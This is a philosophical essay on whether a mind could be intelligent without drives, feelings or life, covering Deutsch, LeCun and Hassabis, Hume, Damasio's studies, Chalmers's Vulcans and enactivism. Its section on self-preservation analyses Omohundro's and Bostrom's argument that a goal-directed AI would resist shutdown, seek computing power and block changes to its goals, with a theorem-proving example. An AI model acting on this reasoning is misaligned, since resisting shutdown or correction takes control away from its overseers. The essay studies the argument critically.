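The physicist David Deutsch denies that there are any mysteries of Chomsky's kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that anyone could explain. Roughly, he argues as follows:

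1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, if it has enough time and memory.
2. The laws of physics allow a universal computer to simulate any physical process, including the thinking of any other mind.
3. The human brain is universal in this sense, so another mind could surpass us only in speed and memory.
4. We can make up for our lack of speed and memory with writing, computers and other technology.
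5. So no other mind could understand something that was permanently beyond us.

If Deutsch is right, a purer mind than ours would have no new kind of understanding. It might take a second to find an explanation that would take us a century, but we could understand that explanation once we had it.

Deutsch moves too quickly from carrying out a computation to understanding something. A person could follow a program's instructions for proving a theorem without understanding why the theorem is true. He therefore needs to show that people can create and understand explanations of anything, as well as carry out any list of instructions.

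Deutsch thinks we create explanations by making guesses and criticising them, not by generalising from observations, so he could say that Wolpert's theorem does not describe us. But there are far more possible guesses than anyone could consider, and something has to determine which ones occur to us first. This acts much like an inductive bias. If the correct explanation of consciousness would be the trillionth we thought of, consciousness would be a mystery in practice, though Deutsch could still say that it was not one in principle.

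### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

A similar disagreement became public in December 2025, when LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he explained that we seem general to ourselves only because we cannot imagine the problems that are beyond us. He had already argued in a Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, that human intelligence is "quite specialized".

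Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on social media that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides.

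This is too strong as a claim about learning from observation. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1963 proof by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a program predicts the next term in any sequence of 0s and 1s from the earlier terms. A second program can run the predictor at each step and output the opposite of its prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor gets every term wrong. Extra time, memory and data would not help it, although a different program could predict the sequence perfectly.

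Hassabis may have meant only that a general system could acquire any computable skill with suitable instruction. For example, someone could tell us how Putnam's sequence works. This claim is more plausible, but it doesn't distinguish brains from ordinary computers. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had enough time and memory, and few people would call it a general intelligence.

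LeCun's main example was chess, which he said humans "suck" at. Hassabis answered that it is amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, as well as science and airliners. Chess is weaker evidence for either side than it seems. Losing to a machine shows that we are not the best at chess, but generality depends on how many things someone can do. Someone who speaks ten languages imperfectly is a more general linguist than someone who speaks one beautifully. People also invented chess for their own amusement, so it was bound to be a game that humans could understand. Our success with quantum mechanics is better evidence for Hassabis, because nobody designed atoms for us to understand.

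LeCun says we play chess badly because we lack the speed and memory to search through enough possible moves, which also fits Deutsch's view. If a chess program examines a million positions a second, a person who spent a minute on each would need just under two years to do one second of its work. We could follow the program's method in principle, but we would be too slow to play a game that way.

Webull reports that LeCun later described the disagreement as largely semantic. He conceded that the brain is in theory equivalent to a universal Turing machine, but said it is very inefficient at most computations and can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions.

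### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

LeCun and three colleagues set out his side of the argument at greater length the following year in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. More generally, they say that humans adapt very well to the kinds of task that mattered in our evolution but cannot reach a high level at many others. They think we do not notice this because we cannot perceive our own blind spots.

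Their point about the number of possible functions is correct. If each square in an 11-by-11 grid is either black or white, there are about 2.7 × 10³⁶ possible patterns. To store an arbitrary way of sorting them into two groups, a mind would need one bit for each pattern, which is over 100,000 times the memory of Lloyd's one-kilogram computer. Almost every way of sorting the patterns is therefore out of reach for us.

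But almost every way of sorting them would also be out of reach for a one-kilogram pure intelligence. The obstacle is limited memory, not our evolutionary history, and we can easily describe the problem. Counting functions shows that no physical mind can learn everything. To show that humans have blind spots that a better mind would lack, Goldfeder and colleagues would need examples of problems that we cannot grasp but another mind of similar size could. They mention echolocation, which is a skill we lack, but we understand how bats do it.

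Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better. This argument isn't decisive, because tasks often don't each need separate effort. Someone who learns arithmetic, for example, can use it in carpentry, navigation and accounting. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure, but say it can also worsen performance when the tasks compete for the same resources. How much a general mind would lose to specialists therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common, and we cannot learn that from the no-free-lunch theorem.

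They propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence* in place of artificial general intelligence. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. The proposal is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject the word "general" and his use of humans as a benchmark.

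Hassabis would probably count a system that met this description as a general intelligence, which supports LeCun's remark that the dispute is partly about words. But the system would still have assumptions. Goldfeder and colleagues say that fast adaptation requires strong assumptions about the world, and they expect an adaptable system to consist of many different parts, some of them specialised. A hospital can treat a wide range of illnesses because it employs specialists, and a mind may likewise owe its range to specialised parts. If so, making every part less specialised could make the mind less capable.

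Among tasks outside the human range, the definition also covers only those with "utility", which excludes infinitely many pointless ones. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful, but suggest economic value or agreement within a society as possible answers, both of which depend on what people want.

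## Could an intelligence have no drives or feelings?

A mind that is pure in the bare sense has no drives or feelings, so it might not care which tasks were useful, and it is unclear whether it would think at all.

Goals, evolved drives and affect usually occur together in people, but they are distinct. A goal is an outcome that a system works towards, changing its methods when circumstances change. An evolved drive is a motive, such as fear or status-seeking, that natural selection built into animals because it helped their ancestors reproduce. Affect is experience that feels good or bad. A hungry woman who goes out for bread has a goal, a drive and an unpleasant feeling. A chess program has the goal of checkmate, but it has no evolved drives and, as far as anyone can tell, no feelings. Someone dozing in a warm bath feels pleasure without pursuing anything.

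### Hume on reason and action

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act, and concluded that it is "the slave of the passions". A merchant can use arithmetic to work out how much he owes, but he does the sum because he wants to settle his debts, and the answer does not make him pay. A walker can use causal reasoning to work out that a path ends at a cliff, but this changes her route only if she minds falling.

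In *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, Sinhababu (2008) defends a strong modern version of this view. He argues that every action requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that reasoning can change our desires only if it starts from another desire. A traveller who wants to be in Paris can reason her way to wanting a train ticket, but knowing the timetable would not make her want one without some prior desire.

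Hume's opponents think that some beliefs can motivate us without the help of a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of someone who goes to a parents' meeting simply because they judge it good to go. A pure intelligence might act on judgements like this. But it would still need to regard some outcomes as better than others, so knowledge of neutral facts would not be enough.

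Hume's argument allows for a motivated mind without strong feelings, because he thought some passions were "calm" and known more from their effects than from how they feel. Kant seems to have gone further. In a lecture passage quoted in Chalmers's *Sentience and Moral Status*, he says that if rational beings could feel neither pleasure nor displeasure, "everything would be the same to them", however much they knew.

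A mind with no goals might have no way to choose what to think about. A program could search for proofs by checking every string of symbols in order of length. But with 50 symbols to choose from, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, so the program would not reach an interesting theorem in any practical amount of time. A mathematician ignores nearly all of these strings because she has some idea of what is worth proving.

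Chalmers considers "pure thinkers", who think about mathematics and philosophy but have no senses, affect or motivation to act. He accepts that they may still want to think about mathematics. They might instead be disposed to think without wanting to, as a tune can come into someone's head, but he isn't sure this is possible.

An intelligence probably needs goals, at least in a thin sense. A brute disposition could determine which thought came next, but a mind whose thoughts merely drifted would be hard to call intelligent. If its dispositions regularly led it to important theorems, and it tried something else whenever a proof failed, it would be hard to deny that it had the goal of proving theorems. Goals in this sense need not come from evolution or involve any feelings.

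### Intelligence without evolved drives

The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins argues in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that intelligence and evolved drives come from different parts of the brain. The neocortex, the folded outer layer that makes up most of a human brain, learns a model of the world. Older regions beneath it produce hunger, fear, anger and lust. Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which shows how to reach a town but has no wish to go there. He thinks engineers could copy the neocortex and leave out most of the rest, but they would have to give the machine goals because he does not expect goals to appear by themselves.

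Yann LeCun similarly denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that humans seek dominance because we evolved as social animals that competed for rank. LeCun has also pointed out that orangutans are clever but mostly solitary and show little interest in dominating one another.

Hawkins's anatomical division is too neat, since parts of the neocortex at the front of the brain help us evaluate options. But his main conclusion doesn't depend on it. None of the usual definitions of intelligence includes fear or a desire for rank, and natural selection explains why we have these drives without implying that every intelligent being must have them.

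In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. On this view, a highly intelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

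Someone may object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would realise that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom replies that his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs about value motivate people, because a designer could build a mind in which such beliefs had no effect or were outweighed by a stronger desire. He also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man, who cares about pain on any day except a future Tuesday. The man's preference seems irrational, but he could still be very good at planning around it, for example by booking all his painful operations for Tuesdays.

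The thesis is plausible partly because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Aquinas, who thought that angels naturally love God, would have said that a perfect intellect also knows what is worth loving. If we used the word his way, we might not call the sand-counter intelligent, but it would be just as good at getting what it wanted.

### Self-preservation without fear

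A mind with no evolved drives might still behave as if it had some. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing robot. It can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off unless its designers take precautions. It also has reasons to acquire more computing power and to prevent anyone from changing its goal. Bostrom calls such aims *instrumental* because they are useful for achieving other goals, and he argues that a wide range of final goals would lead to them.

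Suppose a machine's goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. It proves one a day and will run for another 1,000 days unless its owner switches it off tomorrow, which has a one in ten chance of happening. That risk lowers the number of theorems it can expect to prove by about 100, so it should give up a few days' work if that would remove the risk.

Small changes to the example remove the machine's reason to resist. If its only goal is to finish today's theorem, what happens tomorrow is irrelevant to that goal. If another machine would take over its work, it has little to lose, even if its goal extends into the distant future. Resistance might also fail, or provoke the owner into destroying the machine's results. The machine might not know that it has an owner, or might follow fixed habits instead of comparing the long-term effects of its actions. Its goal might also include obeying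 its owner.

The argument therefore applies to a mind that has lasting goals, understands its situation, chooses actions for their consequences and is more likely to achieve its goals if it survives. Many imagined pure intelligences meet these conditions, but some do not. For example, a pure thinker that could not act could not protect itself, even if it had a reason to.

In a 2019 online debate, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is "dead". LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. That may be true of designers, but it doesn't refute the argument that a machine without safeguards would have a reason to protect itself.

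Instrumental self-preservation differs from fear of death. A frightened man may want to stay alive after he has lost every other reason to live, whereas the theorem-proving machine should switch itself off if a better machine needs the electricity. LeCun and Hawkins are probably right that intelligence does not come with evolved drives, but a mind without those drives would not necessarily be passive or harmless.

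### Does choosing well require emotion?

The neurologist Antonio Damasio has offered evidence that people cannot choose well without emotion. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes Elliot, a man who lost part of his frontal lobes after a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he lost his job, his savings and his marriage. He might spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. He said subjects that had once stirred strong feelings in him no longer did.

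Another of Damasio's patients spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two dates for his next appointment. When Damasio suggested the second date, the patient accepted it at once.

Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis* is that bodily reactions associated with past outcomes help us choose. A slight feeling of dread, for example, may lead us to reject a bad investment before we have worked out what is wrong with it. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues introduced the Iowa gambling task in 1994 to study how such patients make decisions. A player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins the player some money, but some cards also carry a loss.

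| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, continued to prefer A and B.

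In 1997, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested ten healthy players and six patients with this kind of damage. They measured sweating through changes in how well the players' skin conducted electricity, and paused the game at intervals to ask what the players knew. The healthy players began to sweat when about to draw from the bad decks, and began to avoid those decks, before they reported even a hunch about them. Seven of the ten eventually explained which decks were better, and the other three chose well anyway. The patients did not sweat in anticipation, and three of them still chose badly after working out which decks were bad.

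Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) doubted that the healthy players had known so little. They gave players a more detailed questionnaire, in which players rated each deck and estimated its average results. Players' answers showed knowledge of the better strategy more reliably than their choices did. When players chose well, they could nearly always say enough about the decks to explain their choice. The original questions had probably been too vague to reveal this knowledge, so the task does not show that unconscious bodily signals guided the players.

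Maia and McClelland's result doesn't rule out a role for emotion, since a player can know that deck A loses money and also feel uneasy about it. The result also doesn't explain why some patients who knew which decks were bad drew from them anyway. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) proposed that patients with ventromedial damage may do poorly because they have trouble changing their minds. Decks A and B look attractive at first because their large losses come later, so players have to abandon an early preference. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came sooner, the patients did as well as healthy people.

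Emotion can also make choices worse. Baba Shiv and colleagues (2005) gave people 20 chances to bet a dollar on a coin toss, losing it half the time and receiving $2.50 the other half. Each bet returned $1.25 on average, so players who wanted to make money should have bet every time. Patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion bet about 84% of the time, compared with about 58% for healthy players, who became more cautious after losing.

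All of these studies examine human brains that developed with emotion and then lost some of it, so they don't show that every mind needs emotion. Similarly, plucking a bird's feathers would stop it from flying, but it wouldn't show that an aeroplane needs feathers. Elliot had also lost only some of his emotional reactions, so he was not an example of a mind without affect.

The patient who could not choose an appointment illustrates that any finite mind needs a way to decide when to stop thinking. He deliberated for longer than a better date could have justified. Resource rationality handles this problem by taking into account the time and computation that further thought would use, which does not involve feelings. AIXI ranks its options by their expected reward.

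Such a ranking might be a kind of feeling. Chalmers mentions the proposal that affect in a machine is reward, or expected reward, but says there is little consensus about it. If the proposal is correct, a conscious mind that pursued reward would have affect whether or not its designers intended it.

### The Weather Watchers

The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures that are rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they are "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior" and have no disposition to behave in any way (quoted on the blog Atheist Ethicist, 2018).

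On one common theory, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. If a Weather Watcher, which cannot act, can hope for sunshine, this theory is false. A defender might answer that the Weather Watcher would act if it could. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, follows Strawson in rejecting this answer, because a thing's dispositions should not include what it would do if something turned it into an agent. Otherwise, a pile of chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the opera, because it would applaud if someone arranged it into an opera lover.

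Milligan also gives a less exotic example, in which a man hopes that his friend's theory about a strange substance on a distant planet is correct. The man can't do anything to make it correct, and he is interested in the planet only because of his friend, but his hope seems genuine.

Strawson, in *Mental Reality*, defines a mental being as one that has experiences or is currently capable of having them. The Weather Watchers easily qualify, while a machine that plays chess without experiencing anything does not. He says he is expounding an intuition, not offering an argument. Legg and Hutter's measure gives the opposite result. It scores only behaviour, so a Weather Watcher would get the same score as anything else that never did anything, however well it thinks.

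It would also be hard for such creatures to evolve. Natural selection could not favour a mind that never affected behaviour, because it would not help its owner survive or reproduce. Such a mind might still appear as a by-product of something useful.

Strawson thinks that desire is more closely connected with pleasure than with action. In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley accuses him of generalising from the human case, the same mistake Strawson finds in his opponents. Roughley points out that we want many things without expecting to enjoy them. A man may make himself take cold showers for his health, and office cleaners want to empty a bin without looking forward to it. Roughley suggests that the core of wanting is an attitude we could express by saying "Let it be the case that the sun shines".

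Roughley then imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who can neither act nor feel pleasure or displeasure. They still set standards for the weather and notice whether it meets them. He admits that we might not call this "wanting" in the everyday sense.

It is hard to see why a Disaffected Weather Watcher's attitude counts as a preference. A botanist who sorts flowers into red and not red is applying a standard, but she need not want the flowers to be red. We could normally tell whether she did by what she planted, or by whether she was disappointed when a white one opened. A preference can lack either of these signs, but if both are impossible in principle, "Let it be the case" seems to be only a label. It is therefore easier to understand how a mind without affect could have goals if it can act, even if only by directing its own thoughts.

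### Vulcans

Chalmers's *philosophical Vulcans* consciously see, hear, think, make decisions and act, but they have no affective states such as pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. The Vulcans of *Star Trek*, by contrast, have emotions and learn to control them. A philosophical Vulcan would not eat a good meal for enjoyment, but it might spend its life on physics because it judged physics important.

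No known human is like this. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman Chalmers mentions, feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of pleasant experiences. People with anhedonia, which often accompanies depression, feel much less pleasure than others, but they can still suffer.

Chalmers argues that many experiences seem neutral, such as seeing an ordinary wall or remembering a date. He is replying to the objection, which some philosophers might raise, that Vulcans are impossible because every experience feels at least slightly good or bad. Standard scientific models of affect also include a neutral point. So it is plausible that a mind could have only neutral experiences. Whether anything lifeless could have experiences at all is a separate question.

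A better objection is that Vulcans would have no motivation. Chalmers answers that people do many mundane things without feeling anything about them. He also cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge's distinction between *wanting* and *liking*, which appear to depend on different brain systems. Neuroscientists argue that each can operate without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that rats without the dopamine reward system still seem to enjoy tastes.

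These findings show that wanting and liking can separate on particular occasions, but not that a creature that never liked anything could want something. Similarly, any particular banknote might be a forgery, but there could be no forged banknotes if there had never been real ones. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers holds that pleasure and displeasure play a nearly universal role in human decision-making, although he distinguishes desires that involve affect from goals. His view is compatible with Vulcans, since other minds might decide differently.

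Chalmers's strongest reply is that a Vulcan behaves as we would expect a creature with desires to behave. It believes its projects are worthwhile, makes plans and changes them when they fail. He contrasts Vulcans with Radioman, a character invented by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who turns on every radio he sees but does not want to hear the news, enjoy music or achieve anything else. Radioman's habit seems senseless because he sees nothing good in it. But a Vulcan physicist could explain why she was building a telescope, though her explanation would not mention enjoyment.

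### Would it be wrong to kill a Vulcan?

A being has *moral status* if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake. Many people think moral status depends on the capacity for pleasure or suffering, in which case a Vulcan, which has neither, has no moral status. But Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to avoid an hour's drive. He also thinks we should not kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human.

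Not everyone shares these intuitions, so he offers an argument as well:

1. Imagine a woman whose feelings are extremely faint. At her best she is barely pleased, and at her worst she is barely uncomfortable.
2. If Vulcans do not matter, either this woman matters as much as anyone else or she matters much less.
3. If she matters as much as anyone else, a tiny difference in feeling between her and a Vulcan makes an enormous moral difference.
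4. If she matters much less, then real people with weak feelings probably matter less than people with strong ones, which Chalmers finds monstrous.

An opponent could accept the third step, because small differences sometimes matter. For example, a person needs only one share to vote at a company's meeting. We know why companies have this rule, but it is much less clear why a few faint pleasures should qualify someone for full moral status, especially if her friendships and work seem to matter much more to her.

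Smithies argues in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status* (2025) that moral status requires pleasure or displeasure. He and Chalmers both deny moral status to *zombies*, which behave like us but have no experiences, although Chalmers does so more tentatively. Smithies argues that we can't explain why consciousness is necessary for moral status unless we deny that it is sufficient. He concludes that if we exclude zombies, we have to exclude Vulcans too.

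According to Chalmers, Smithies's main argument rests on two claims. The first is that nothing is valuable for a being unless it is connected with what the being would find attractive if it were rational and aware. The second is that the reasons that justify our actions come from affect. Chalmers is inclined to reject both. He thinks, for example, that a Vulcan's belief in the importance of science gives it a reason to do research.

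Chalmers rejects the view that only pleasure and suffering can make a life go better or worse. That view would offer a simple explanation of why consciousness matters, since only a conscious being could have a good or bad life. It would also mean that neither Vulcans nor zombies could have one. But Chalmers thinks that if two people had exactly the same experiences, and one had real friends while the other was the victim of an elaborate deception, the first would be better off. If friendship and achievement have value apart from how they feel, it is harder to explain why a zombie's achievements would count for nothing. Chalmers suggests that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being, but he calls this speculative, and it comes close to restating what he needs to explain.

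Smithies also suggests that people who want to protect Vulcans may be confusing moral status with moral significance. A forest may be significant because of what it does for people and animals, even if it does not matter for its own sake. Chalmers replies that it would be just as wrong to kill a Vulcan whose death affected nobody else. Many people would probably agree with Chalmers, but his reply gives Smithies no new reason to do so.

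Smithies also describes a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. The blob is conscious, but it is hard to see how anyone could make its life better or worse. Chalmers is unsure whether it has moral status, but is more confident that creatures that consciously think or act do. A contributor to *would you kill a vulcan to save a shrimp*, an online discussion, notes that a Vulcan might be no more sophisticated than a shrimp, and asks whether it is wrong to kill video game characters. Chalmers could say that we have no good reason to think those characters are conscious. A conscious shrimp that could not suffer is a harder case for him, because it may be closer to the blob than to the Vulcan physicist.

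The philosopher Luke Roelofs proposes that moral status depends on conscious states that motivate, including beliefs about what is valuable. On this view, the Vulcan physicist has moral status and the blob does not, but a pure thinker with no motivation may also lack it. Chalmers thinks killing a pure thinker would be a serious wrong, comparable to killing an ordinary human.

Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy, roughly the ability to govern oneself, can give a being moral status even if nothing is good or bad for it. On this view, we might have to respect a Vulcan's decisions without settling whether its life can go well. Mogensen notes that some plausible accounts of autonomy require consciousness, so his proposal would not necessarily protect zombies.

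*Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (2024) agrees that Vulcans give us some reason to extend moral status to all conscious beings, but argues that trying to explain why consciousness matters may lead to the view that some unconscious beings matter too. Chalmers allows for this possibility. If he had to choose, he would kill a chicken rather than a whole planet of zombies, because he is not certain enough that zombies don't matter.

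The disagreement could affect how people treat machines. Chalmers thinks engineers have a clearer idea of how to build perception and thought than affect, so the first conscious machines might be Vulcans. Designers who leave out affect avoid creating anything they could wrong if Smithies is right, but if Chalmers is right, they may create minds that cannot suffer but would still be seriously wrong to destroy.

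## Must a thinking thing be alive?

Chalmers's Vulcan physicist thinks her research is important, although she feels nothing about it. Some philosophers and biologists doubt that anything could be important to a machine, even in this unfeeling way, because a machine is not alive. They think minds grow out of the effort living things make to stay alive, and that a lifeless thing could at most imitate a mind. If they are right, pure intelligence in the bare sense is impossible, because anything alive has a body and needs.

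### Systems that produce themselves

In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-production", for the continual process by which a living system maintains its own parts and boundary. They thought this process distinguished living things. Under their definition, quoted in *Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory* (2010), the parts of the system must keep regenerating the network of processes that produced them, and they must make the system a distinct unit in space.

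A bacterium meets both conditions. Its enzymes help make more enzymes and the fatty molecules of its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to react. If a virus bursts the membrane, the enzymes drift apart and production stops.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, contrasts cells with factories and computers. A car factory turns raw materials into cars but does not produce itself. Such systems are *allopoietic*, meaning they produce something other than themselves.

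Maturana and Varela's definition does not mention carbon, DNA or ancestors, so a factory that made all its own machines and rebuilt its own walls would come much closer to meeting it. Bruiger points out that a self-repairing machine might consist of parts that cannot repair themselves, whereas an animal consists of cells that are themselves autopoietic. This difference is real, but self-repairing parts can't be a requirement for life, because a bacterium's enzymes do not repair themselves either.

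### Why events matter to a living thing

An organism, unlike a stone, lasts only as long as it keeps replacing the matter it is made of. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that this gives living things a stake in what happens. In a passage quoted in *The body social*, he calls an organism's existence "its own function, its own concern, its own continuous achievement".

Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson later combined Jonas's idea with autopoiesis. Their approach, a form of enactivism, supports an argument that goes roughly as follows:

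1. A living thing exists only because it keeps rebuilding itself, and if it stops, it dies.
2. Some events therefore help it to continue, and others threaten it.
3. These events are good or bad for the organism itself, whatever an observer thinks of them.
4. An organism that responds to events as good or bad for itself is making sense of its world, and this is the simplest form of mind.
5. A thing that does not have to keep itself going has nothing at stake, so it has no mind.

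When a bacterium swims towards sugar, for example, the sugar is food because the bacterium lives on it, not because of anything in the sugar's chemistry.

Autopoiesis by itself does not explain why the bacterium swims in the right direction, because a system either keeps producing itself or does not, and once it has stopped, it is too late to act. Enactivists therefore add *adaptivity*, the ability to tell when things are getting worse and do something about it. According to *Pregnant Agencies*, adaptivity also separates organisms from other things that tend to fall apart, since only living systems work against their own decay. A candle flame, for example, needs wax but does nothing to find more.

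With this addition, some enactivists no longer insist on autopoiesis. *Knowing the Knowing. Non-dual Meditative Practice From an Enactive Perspective* quotes a passage saying that making sense of the world requires "not autopoiesis but adaptive autonomy". Roughly, an autonomous system is a fragile network of processes that sustains its own identity. This seems to leave room for a machine that is fragile and sustains itself.

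The last step of the argument is also much weaker than the others. The first four steps give a reason to think that being alive is one way for events to matter to something, but they do not show that it is the only way.

Much of what matters to people also has little to do with survival. *Bringing the autistic lifeworld to supportive technology design* describes a blind person and a deaf person waiting at the same crossing, one listening for the signal and the other watching for the light. The importance of both signals is easy to trace to the danger of being run over. A mathematician's interest in prime numbers is harder to trace to survival, and a hunger striker's cause is harder still. Enactivists can reply that only a creature that already cared about staying alive could have developed these concerns. That may be how they developed on Earth, but other minds may have a different history.

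### Whose intelligence does a machine have?

Bruiger uses Jonas's idea to argue that a machine has no intelligence of its own. An organism depends precariously on its surroundings, and he thinks this is why things matter to organisms and not to machines. A reward can train a dog because the dog already has needs. A program's reward makes no difference to the program, and its goals are the programmer's. He concludes that unless an AI is an artificial organism, its intelligence belongs to its creators.

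Bruiger calls this kind of dependence *embodiment*, so putting a program into a robot is not enough to embody it. In his earlier paper, he says that embodiment is a history of relations with an environment, which develops through natural selection. He also suspects that a universal machine that can take on any goal but has none of its own may be a contradiction in terms. Such a machine is close to a pure intelligence in the bare sense.

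His argument confuses the question of whose goal a system pursues with the question of whose ability it uses. Suppose a programmer who is poor at chess writes a program that learns the game by playing against itself and then beats her every time. She chose the goal, but the skill can't be hers because she doesn't have it. Similarly, an accountant who works out how to reduce a client's tax bill uses her own intelligence to pursue the client's goal.

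Bruiger could answer that the accountant has her own reasons for taking the job, such as paying her rent, while the program has none. But this shows only that the program lacks purposes of its own. A goal can belong to someone who did not choose it. Natural selection gave us our fear of heights and our love for our children, and we still regard them as ours.

### Could anything matter to a machine?

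*Functionalism* offers a more general reply. On this view, a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. Pain, for example, is roughly whatever state results from injury and makes a creature protect the injured part and want the state to end. An octopus has a very different brain from ours, but it can be in pain if something inside it plays this role. Philosophers call the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state *multiple realisability*. As Seth notes, it does not follow that every material will do. People can make a knife out of steel, flint or glass, but not out of a material too soft to hold an edge.

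A functionalist can ask what "mattering" is supposed to add. A warehouse robot might monitor its battery, stop work to recharge when it runs low, keep away from the stairs and order its own spare parts. If events matter to a system when it detects threats to itself and acts to prevent them, they matter to this robot. Anyone who says the robot still lacks something needs to explain what it is. Otherwise, mattering seems to be an undefined property that living things have by stipulation.

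One answer is that the robot has nothing to lose. If its battery runs out, it sits on the floor until someone recharges it, whereas death is permanent. But a tardigrade, an animal up to about a millimetre long, can dry out, almost entirely stop its metabolism for years and revive in water. Engineers could also make the robot more vulnerable by giving it a memory that was permanently erased whenever the power failed. It would be strange if this turned it into a thinker, since it would still make the same calculations.

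The enactivists' better answer is that the robot's goals are arbitrary in a way that a bacterium's are not. An engineer could reverse one line of code so that the robot tried to drain its battery, and it would be the same robot with a different goal. A bacterium that worked against its own upkeep would soon die. Its goal comes from the activity that makes it exist, so the goal doesn't depend on a programmer or an observer's interpretation.

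I think this identifies something that living things have and ordinary robots lack. But it is an account of where goals come from, and a system may not need goals of this kind to think. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is correct, an arbitrary goal such as counting grains of sand can guide planning and reasoning as well as any other.

Someone could instead say that events matter to a creature when it feels good or bad about them. This would define mattering, but the argument would then be about affect, and Vulcans would be a counterexample if they are possible. Bruiger cannot easily use this definition, since he says that valuing something need not involve conscious feeling.

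### Picking out what is relevant

In a different argument, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024, *Naturalizing relevance realization*) claim that only living things can work out what is relevant in an open-ended world. They distinguish *small worlds*, in which every problem is well defined, from the *large world* in which organisms live. Chess is a small world because its rules determine which facts are relevant. A player never has to consider whether the weather affects how a bishop moves.

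Suppose, by contrast, that a hotel guest wakes up and smells smoke. The heat of the door handle and the distance to the ground are relevant. The pattern on the carpet is probably irrelevant, unless it shows which way the stairs are. There is no complete list of facts for her to check, and the relevant ones share no single property.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that an algorithm, meaning a procedure that a universal Turing machine could carry out, cannot solve this problem from scratch. To search for the relevant facts, it must first know where to search, and finding that out requires another search, and so on without end. A rule of thumb such as "feel the door before opening it" helps only someone who has already recognised that the rule applies.

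They think organisms escape the regress because they have goals of their own, which ultimately come from their need to stay alive. Their example is water, which is a thick syrup that a single-celled paramecium has to drill through, but a thin fluid that flows over a porpoise's streamlined body. Each animal's body and needs largely determine which properties of water matter to it, so neither has to start with a neutral list and search for the important ones.

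This is a good description of how animals avoid the regress. A bacterium has receptors for only a small number of chemicals, so it does not search through every feature of its surroundings. It has those receptors because ancestors with them reproduced more. But if inherited structure can stop the regress, structure that an engineer provides should be able to stop it too. Inductive bias plays the same role in learning.

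Jaeger and colleagues would say that such a machine is still confined to the small world its programmer defined, even if it learns without supervision. An organism can handle situations nobody foresaw, and its goals, its possible actions and the opportunities it finds keep changing one another. They argue that no algorithm can capture this process completely.

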